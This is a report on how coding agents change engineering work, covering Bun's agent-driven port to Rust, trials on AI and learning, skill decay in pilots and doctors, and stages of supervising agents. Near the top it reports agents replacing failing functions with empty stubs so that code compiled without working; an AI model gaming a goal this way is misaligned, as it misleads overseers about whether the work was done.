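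Claude also made an architectural decision. Sumner wanted to split the code into about 100 packages so that it would build faster, but some depended on each other in circles. He had agents work out where the code causing the problem should go, write that down and then move the code.

Several mistakes came from decisions that Sumner had not realized he was leaving open. When he asked for all the packages to compile, meaning that the computer accepts the code as valid, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He had defined the goal too loosely, and he fixed it by adding a rule for the reviewing agents.

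The tests also missed a placeholder value of 64 that Claude left in place of a size of 2,048. The mistake cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from about 8.4 million to 270,000, and Bun crashed on some real projects that had more. Choosing a constant would normally count as execution, but this one limited what customers could do with the product. The port introduced 19 known errors, including this one, and the team has since fixed them all. By July, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

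Sumner kept the decisions about risk and made them one at a time. He merged the new code on May 14, when he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. A month later, before Bun had made a regular release of it, Anthropic took the risk of using it in its own product, Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by searching the installed program for traces of Rust, and estimated that the new code was running on millions of devices.

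The release took much longer than the rewrite. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of promised release dates that slipped from July 7 to at least mid-August. Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27 in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* Both writers are critics of the project. The backlog could reflect cautious maintainers or many low-value proposals, but agents were clearly proposing changes much faster than the project was accepting them.

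### Which decisions are moving

Decisions about goals, priorities and acceptable risk look like the ones most likely to stay with engineers. Sumner chose to spend a week on an experiment because he was tired of worrying about crashes, and he decided when users should get the result. These choices depend on what somebody wants and who will bear any loss, so a more capable agent doesn't automatically take them over. Agents can still propose goals, and Epoch found that their suggestions for research were often promising.

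This conclusion rests more on the kind of decisions involved than on measurements showing that agents make them badly. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving, and IdeaTaste measures only how closely agents' choices match people's. Companies can also delegate risk by setting a limit in advance. For example, a person at a shop can decide once that an agent may approve refunds below $50, and the agent then applies that decision thousands of times.

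Engineers are already handing agents the choice of approach wherever a test can quickly show whether it worked, as well as the job of breaking a project into tasks. At Bun, agents have begun to decide what to work on, at least for small repairs. A program continuously feeds unusual input to Bun's code and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which submits a fix for people to review. In August, Piirainen quoted Sumner as saying that "most of Bun's PRs [pull requests] come from Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier most had come from people prompting Claude. Anthropic's session study would leave out most work like this.

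Architecture is harder to assign to either engineers or agents. Architectural decisions matter so much because they are hard to reverse, and Sumner writes that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. If agents can now make such a change in 11 days, a bad choice is easier to undo, and there is less reason for a person to make the decision. But Bun already had a huge set of tests that worked in any language, and the program was meant to behave as it had before. Changing how a shop records refunds is different because its accounts, stored data and partners' systems all depend on the old format, and rewriting the code quickly doesn't change them.

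Engineers and agents also split the work of deciding what counts as done. Agents can write and run tests, but someone has to notice that code can compile without working, or that a retry test should include a lost reply. Sumner's rule about the existing tests was a good definition of done because years of earlier work had gone into them, but a new feature such as refunds has no such tests.

Even where people keep the important decisions, making them may not take long. Sumner spent about three hours preparing for the porting guide, but most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. If the port is typical, engineers still set the plan but spend most of their time on supervision. Planning would fill more of their time only if agents also took over the supervision and engineers started many more projects, which is roughly the future Voss expects.

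## How delegation affects learning a new skill

Engineers who supervise an agent will sometimes have to judge code built on tools they have never used. In the past, they would have learned such tools by writing code with them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested whether programmers still learn a new tool when AI helps them use it.

### The Trio experiment

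Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. All wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code lets a program do other things while it waits for something slow, so an online shop's program, for example, can keep serving customers while it waits for the payment company to confirm a refund.

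After a short warm-up without AI, participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

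All participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI. In 14 questions, they had to find errors in code, work out what code does, and explain Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because syntax errors are easy to fix with AI or a web search.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about one trial in a hundred (p = 0.010). The size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough calculation for two groups of 26 gives a range from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

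People with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). The 35-minute limit probably hides part of the difference, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The assistant could have solved both tasks almost immediately, but most people didn't use it that way, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

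Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship program, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new library than about beginners learning to program.

### What the errors taught

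Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had the assistant.

Some of these errors directly teach how Trio works. An asynchronous function doesn't run until the programmer adds the word "await" to the call. If she forgets, Python warns that the function never ran, and she has to find out why. The quiz tested the same idea a few minutes later. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code, which is consistent with what they had practiced, since both groups had read plenty of code but only one had done much debugging.

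This explanation is plausible but untested. Shen and Tamkin didn't plan the comparison of question types in advance, and they didn't control how many errors participants ran into. They could test it by giving some learners an assistant that writes the code but leaves the errors for them to fix.

The recordings make it less likely that people learn from the act of typing code. Nine participants pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took about as long as people without AI, but scored no better than those who pasted it.

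### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
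| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

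The data can't show that these patterns of use caused the quiz scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask a few conceptual questions and write the code herself, and she would have done well on the quiz in any case. Other participants may have kept asking the assistant to fix things because they were lost. The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, so one unusually good programmer could account for much of it. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish causation.

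### Whether agents make it worse

Shen and Tamkin tested a 2024 chat model, whereas engineers now use agents that edit files themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because the participants in their trial who did the least thinking learned the least, and agents require even less thinking.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of that prediction. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, and finally had 20 minutes to add features to the game with only the chatbot to help.

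Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but understood it much less, with a comprehension gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were still slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. That adjustment is questionable because the agent affected the quality of the first version.

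The result only partly supports Shen and Tamkin's prediction, because the trial had no group without AI and, as Balepur and colleagues point out, knowing your own code is different from having a skill you can use elsewhere. The trial does show that the option to review changes isn't enough to ensure that students understand the code. The six students who let the agent's edits through without looking averaged 62% on comprehension. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, though they had also done better on a web programming test beforehand, and even they fell short of the chatbot group's average.

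### A later test, and people with a reason to learn

Another weakness of the Trio trial is that participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. The gap matters little if people with AI catch up later, or if everyone soon forgets. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 first-year students solve three problems in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or a Google search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group scored 69%. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, compared with 53% and 52% for the search group.

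The gap neither closed nor grew in two days. But some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which favors people who wrote them. For example, right after the session, 85% of the search group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group also finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the search group, and could have spent the extra time studying. Two days is also short for a skill that, according to Shen and Tamkin, ideally forms over months or years.

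Motivation is harder to judge from these trials. Shen and Tamkin's participants earned the same fee whatever they learned and might never use Trio again. In the first pilot, on a different platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. An engineer who will have to maintain Trio code for years has a better reason to learn it. But her manager may also want twice as many pull requests, which, like the instruction to work fast, pushes her to delegate.

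If her agent knows Trio, she probably doesn't need to know its syntax, but she may still need to understand the ideas behind the library. When one task in a Trio group fails, the library cancels the others. If the shop's program sends several refunds in one group, one failure can interrupt the program while it waits to hear about another refund, which the payment company may already have paid. An engineer who doesn't know this rule has no reason to check what the program does next.

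Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding because they think people need these skills to check AI's work. But their participants answered quiz questions rather than reviewing an agent's changes to a real project. It is unknown how much a 17-point gap in quiz scores would matter in that kind of review.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

Outside programming, several trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). The later gain narrowly missed the usual threshold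 for statistical significance. The first gain may be too high, because more students with AI admitted breaking the test rules. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

Both groups studied for the same length of time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. This probably explains some of the difference from the Trio trial, because reading teaches the facts and concepts that Contractor and Reyes tested, whereas people learn debugging largely by doing it. The students could also win money for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn.

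The largest trial tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned classes in statistics, machine learning, optimization and similar subjects, with 7,200 students in all, to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools included practice tutors, simulations and coaches that ask questions. On exams without AI, classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than classes still waiting for them (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. Li and colleagues can't tell which tools worked, because each class used its own mix.

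Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. Three of the studies, covering four experiments, taught programming. One of them, reported in the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), compared students who had ChatGPT, students who had a tutor called Iris that gave hints but no full solutions, and students who had no AI. The table gives each effect relative to learners without AI.

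| Learners | AI they could use | Effect on a test without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 275 students across all three groups, one 90-minute Java exercise | Iris, hints only | −0.07 |
| The same exercise | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, ten sessions of Python | Codex, an early code-writing model | −0.05 at once, +0.41 a week later |
| 107 university students, Python | ChatGPT, with pasting accidentally blocked | +0.25 |
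| 69 university students, Python | ChatGPT | +0.42 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. Together they suggest that for students learning to program, a chat assistant makes little difference on average or helps slightly, which is much less alarming than the Trio result. But the pool leaves out working professionals, so it excludes Shen and Tamkin's trial, and the newest models in the pooled studies are older than today's agents.

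An average near zero can hide opposite effects. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024), which appears to be an early version of the research behind the table's last two rows, reports that students learned more when they asked ChatGPT for explanations and less when they asked it for solutions. It also reports that copying and pasting made it easier to ask for solutions. These findings match the six patterns in the Trio trial.

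Trials that randomly assigned advice on using AI well, which the Trio trial did not do, have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which 95 engineering students reviewed course material. Those who followed a structured way of prompting gained 0.86 standard deviations, and those who used AI without guidance gained 0.09. In another study, 572 students studied Esperanto, and written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made no detectable difference. Limiting the AI can at least prevent harm. Turkish high school students who practiced math with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group on their exam, while those whose version withheld direct answers scored about the same as the control group.

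AI built to teach can also match human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a study by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi of 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who used the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted, so the study did not test AI alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Its AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote practice problems and talked with the students.

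AI tutors have students practice, while a coding agent does the work that would have given the engineer practice. The gains from AI tutors are therefore weak evidence about what engineers learn at work.

### Agents that teach

Some researchers want to build teaching into the coding agent. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (July 2026) argue that developers used to learn by accident while they searched for answers and compared solutions, and that tools now have to restore that learning on purpose. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside Claude Code in the developer's editor.

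In the paper's example, which is close to the refund problem, a developer asks Claude Code to fix the way a payment program retries failed messages. The agent replaces fixed retries with ones that wait longer each time and adds a random delay so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. SHIELD has Claude Code record what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other agents compare the ideas in that record with a map of what the developer already knows. If an idea looks new to her, a question in a side panel asks her to explain the key idea behind the change. She can answer whenever she likes. If her answer shows a gap, she gets a short lesson and later a second question to check that she understood it.

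SHIELD doesn't interrupt her, and it skips what she already knows. But its lessons come from Claude Code's reasoning, so if that reasoning leaves out the risk that a retry pays a customer twice, SHIELD probably won't teach her about it. The lessons also explain a fix she didn't make. If Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn from errors they solve themselves, she may learn less from an explanation than from the debugging it replaces.

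Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, have not yet run a user study and offer only "promising feedback" from demonstrations inside the company. They overstate the Trio trial when they write that people who delegated everything had the steepest decline in skill. Those people scored 39% on the quiz, while people who kept asking the assistant to debug scored 24%. Nobody took the quiz twice, so the trial couldn't measure a decline.

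Commercial products already have teaching features. In Explanatory mode, Claude Code explains its choices as it works, and in Learning mode it also leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. ChatGPT has a Study Mode. Shen and Tamkin mention these modes as possible remedies but did not test them.

The closest tests had different results. Iris, the hint-only tutor in Munich, raised students' motivation, which ChatGPT did not, but it did not increase how much they learned in a 90-minute exercise. Guided Learning, Google's equivalent of Study Mode, did better in a trial described by Contractor and Reyes. The trial randomly assigned 48 math classes in Sierra Leone to use it in half their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks, pupils who used it were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations. Eight weeks of lessons is a fairer test of a tutor than one exercise, but the subject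 was school math, and a teacher decided when pupils used it.

An engineer at work has to choose the slower mode herself. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), nearly all the engineering students said they preferred to learn through effort but that AI tempted them to take shortcuts. Some doubted that programming would remain a useful skill. Balepur and colleagues found the same conflict in behavior. Students who had used the agent knew they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent for new tasks. One rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run."

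## Whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have

The learning trials tested people who were new to a tool or a subject. An engineer who once spent a week tracking down a double refund already knows how such code fails, but she might forget after two years of letting an agent write the payment code. Researchers studied this kind of loss long before coding agents existed, because soldiers, pilots and surgeons also have skills they rarely use.

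### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 457 reports. It compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months.

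All of those skills had a physical component, which software engineering mostly lacks. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) compared physical tasks with cognitive ones, such as solving problems and making decisions. Averaged over breaks of every length, performance fell by about 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. Accuracy also fell three times as much as speed. If this applies to code, an out-of-practice engineer will make more mistakes well before she gets noticeably slower.

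These averages may exaggerate the risk for engineers. About 88% of Arthur and colleagues' results came from laboratory studies. Half came from tests within a week of training, and only three of 178 came from tests after more than a year. Most research of this kind tests people who have just learned something, and *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review of studies of doctors, found little data on fully qualified doctors. Arthur and colleagues also left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break. An engineer who reads and corrects an agent's code every day does something similar.

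Skill decay also depends on the type of work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found only modest decay on complex tasks but more decay on tasks that demanded more thinking. Software engineering is both complex and mentally demanding, so these findings point in opposite directions for engineers. Rates of decay also vary a lot between skills. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept between 60% and 76% of their gains after a year, depending on the measure.

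### Pilots who supervise automation

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they are experienced, still working, and spend most of each flight supervising machines. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director calculates which movements to make, and the flight management computer follows the route. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took these systems away in stages. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

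The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, and those who rarely practiced it did about as well as those who practiced more. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with it. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it, but the pilots failed to keep track of where the plane was and what had to happen next.

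Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly switched off the warnings that would normally identify them. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
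| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning, 8 of them at least four times |

Almost every pilot saw that something was wrong, but many did not check the other instruments or work out the cause in time.

The study can't show that these pilots had become worse, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group that flew without automation. Three of the 16 did not report much initial training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at diagnosing them. The pilots were also volunteers, and the copilot had instructions not to point out problems, so the same faults would probably cause fewer errors on a real flight.

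A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues fills part of this gap. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to spot abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that pilots' thinking skills fade faster than their hand-flying. It is less clear how much automation contributes when pilots keep flying.

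Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. They regularly asked the pilots in their study what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). But distracted pilots can make errors even if their skills are intact, so the correlation doesn't show that years of inattention had worn the skills away.

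### Doctors before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced software that helps detect adenomas, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

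The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Zhou's main criticism is that the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. They did measure that the later group contained fewer women, but this can't explain the result, because men have more adenomas and the detection rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. There were also too few examinations to analyze each doctor separately. The fall in the average number of adenomas per examination was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced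 adenomas did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes the result as a signal from a single study rather than a demonstrated effect.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They did 648 examinations without AI in the three months after it arrived, so they never stopped practicing, and three months is a short time to lose something built up over 28 years. They may instead have become used to the software's help and looked less carefully on days without it. Zhou cites research in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software, which would fit either explanation.

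A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it, and found no lasting loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 used AI |
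| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Experienced doctors' rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Their rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |

The small drop among experienced Norwegian doctors was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of a detection to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss is still possible. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but once they worked without it again, their detection rate was not reliably different from where it started.

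The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian measure excludes very small polyps, and the Polish doctors had no trouble with advanced growths, so AI could have made doctors worse only at spotting the smallest ones. The Norwegian doctors also worked entirely without AI in the last period, so any who had lost some skill had time to recover it. The colonoscopy evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak.

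### What engineers report about themselves

The evidence about software engineers is mostly self-reported. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 93% of whom used AI several times a day. From a list of problems that AI-generated code had caused for people, 73.7% selected over-dependence on AI tools and 64.2% selected skill degradation or weaker problem-solving. Jahan and colleagues say these answers do not establish a measurable change in ability.

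There are other reasons not to read the 64.2% as the share of engineers who have lost skills. The question did not specify whose skills had suffered, so respondents may have been thinking of colleagues. People are also more likely to mention a problem when it is on a list they are given. When asked for an example of AI causing trouble in a project, only 16 of the 109 people who answered described relying on it too much. And 64.2% of respondents, coincidentally the same share, said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. Both could be true, since an engineer can learn one thing while forgetting another.

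Only about a third of the respondents had six or more years of experience, so many answers are probably about skills that never formed. One developer told the interviewers that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot", but had only one or two years of experience.

Anthropic's staff interviews give more detailed accounts, which differ. One employee said they used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then recall the details in conversation, but now have to ask the AI. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". These impressions may be wrong, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster.

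In *Stack Underflow*, a 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, Jarett Malouf describes taking a coding test after more than ten years of coding experience. Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company, could explain the solution and could have taught it, but got stuck almost immediately when writing the code and gave up. Malouf wrote that the "high-level architectural know-how was still there", but the ability to carry it out had withered.

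The test involved building a tree, a basic way of organizing data that many working engineers rarely write by hand, so Malouf might have struggled with it before AI as well. Malouf also stopped early, so we can't tell from the essay whether an hour of practice would have brought the skill back. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review, lists skill atrophy among the documented problems of AI-assisted coding but treats practitioners' anecdotes as a signal that needs support from other evidence.

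METR's trials are closer to a direct test, because experienced developers did randomly chosen tasks without AI. But METR compared those tasks with AI-assisted ones, not with the same developers' work from before they had AI, so the trials can't show whether the developers had become slower at working without it.

### Whether planning skill fades too

Malouf's account suggests that engineers can forget how to write code and still know how to design a system. If so, the loss would matter less to engineers who become planners. But Malouf took only a coding test, so the claim that the architectural knowledge survived is a self-assessment.

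Some argue that planning skill will fade too, because engineers build design judgment by writing and repairing code. For example, an engineer gives each refund an identifying number because she has seen what goes wrong without one. According to an Anthropic employee, an engineer looking for a bug also reads documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and in the process builds "a model of how the system works". This happens much less when Claude goes straight to the problem.

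The Trio trial gives this argument some support, since the programmers who had to fix more errors themselves learned more. But it tested how people gain knowledge, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced engineers lose theirs. An engineer's general understanding of how retries fail may last for decades, though her knowledge of her company's system will go out of date faster because agents keep changing that system.

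The counter-argument is that engineers who delegate the coding can design more often and see the results sooner. One Anthropic employee said that a cycle of building, scheduling meetings and revising had gone from a couple of weeks to a couple of hours. Another said that testing ideas faster had sped up learning in some areas. This should help most with decisions whose flaws show up quickly, such as the layout of a refund page. It helps less with architecture, where a mistake may stay hidden for months however fast an agent writes the code.

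Engineers are also probably not getting more practice at design. In the surveys, they reported spending about as much time on it as before but having less control over it. The work on design fixation suggests that approving an agent's plan exercises different abilities from devising one.

The designers of cockpit automation made a similar promise, that it would, among other things, give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. In their study of pilots, Casner and colleagues found some of the worst problems in that task. The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills, so losing those can't explain their poor navigation. A better explanation is that the flight management computer had taken over the navigation itself.

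If the same is true of software, an engineer could stop writing code and keep her design judgment, as long as she still does the designing. An agent that plans would be a bigger threat to her planning skill. This is an inference from one small study of a different job, and engineers' design skills may be less safe than the comparison suggests. Moving an aircraft's controls is fairly separate from navigating, whereas engineers work out part of a design while they write the code.

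### Whether the lost skills still matter

Some engineers accept that they are losing skills and don't mind. In the Anthropic interviews, one employee reported "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer, but said the skills were no longer needed and "could come back if they ever needed to." Another objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will one day go back to the way it was, which that person did not expect.

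The claim that nobody needs the skills is convincing for some of them. Malouf points out that engineers working in Python could safely forget assembly code, the low-level instructions earlier programmers wrote. Agents write correct syntax, and the computer rejects most syntax errors anyway, so engineers have little need to remember how to write a loop. The claim becomes more convincing as agents improve.

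The comparison with compilers is much weaker for the skills engineers need to judge an agent's work. Unlike a compiler, an agent has to guess what a request like "add refunds" means, so somebody has to recognize a wrong guess. Malouf similarly argues that an agent debugging code sometimes pursues the wrong explanation and leaves the code too tangled for it to repair, and an engineer who can't read the code is then stuck.

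People who once had these skills could plausibly regain them. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that relearning something usually takes less time than learning it the first time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, a precaution that is necessary only because people can recover quickly. The Norwegian doctors' results are consistent with either no loss or a fast recovery.

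Engineers also usually have time to relearn. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail may have less than a minute to diagnose the fault, but an engineer deciding whether to queue payments or process them immediately can spend two days reading about queues first. She would have less time during an outage, when customers can't pay and the agent's repairs aren't working.

The main weakness of this reply is that people relearn a skill only if they notice they need it. An engineer who has forgotten how to write a tree finds out as soon as she tries, but one who no longer thinks to ask about lost replies will approve the refund code without realizing she missed anything. Some of the most important planning skills are of this kind, because they consist of thinking of a question nobody has asked.

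### Practicing without AI

Some engineers at Anthropic deliberately work without AI. One said that "every once in a while" they don't ask Claude to solve a problem even though they know it could, because this keeps them sharp. The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the Polish study also called for regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring. This advice is reasonable, but neither it nor the engineer's habit is evidence that practicing without AI preserves skills.

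The 2025 meta-analysis indirectly supports working without AI from time to time, since it identifies occasional chances to perform a skill as one of the factors that may affect how fast it decays. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because the doctors in it still did many examinations without AI and their detection rate fell anyway. If the fall was a real loss of skill, mixing work with and without AI was not enough to prevent it.

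Aviation has more experience with this problem, and what pilots practice seems to matter as much as how often. Eleven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but they left the flight director on, so they were moving the controls by following the computer's instructions. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain a pilot's ability to read the instruments. Similarly, programmers in the Trio trial who retyped the assistant's code did the typing but not the thinking, and they learned no more than those who pasted it.

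Regular training did not clearly help either. Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. With so few pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. They recommend more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators could provide it.

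For an engineer, the equivalent would be to diagnose unfamiliar failures without an agent, or to design a feature before seeing the agent's plan. A company could save old bugs for this. It might give an engineer the refund code from before the fix, a complaint from a customer who received $80 instead of $40, and an afternoon to find the cause. Writing another routine feature by hand would take just as long and give her less practice at the skills that seem to fade fastest.

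## Why lost skill weakens supervision

An engineer who forgets how to write a tree data structure can have an agent write it. Forgetting how to diagnose a failure is more serious, because she needs that skill to check the agent's work. How much this matters depends on what supervising an agent involves, and on whether other agents, tests or mathematical proofs can do the checking for her.

### The stages of supervision

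Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, divided this work into five stages. The supervisor plans by working out the goal, the limits and the strategy, then teaches by turning the plan into commands the machine can carry out. She monitors the machine while it runs and intervenes if something goes wrong, either by changing the commands or by taking control herself. Afterwards she learns from what happened, which helps her plan the next job.

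Park and colleagues adapted these stages to coding agents. Each of their 19 developers brought a task from their own project, worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings. They did not list the skills involved, so the last column of the table is inferred from what the developers did.

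| Stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan's scheme | Skill it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits, approach and conditions for success | Plan, and the first part of Teach | Foreseeing what could go wrong |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and changes as it works | Monitor | Recognizing a wrong direction early |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | Judging what is safe to leave alone |
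| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests, tries the feature | Part of Monitor | Finding errors and omissions |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach | Diagnosing a fault well enough to describe it |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene | Writing code |
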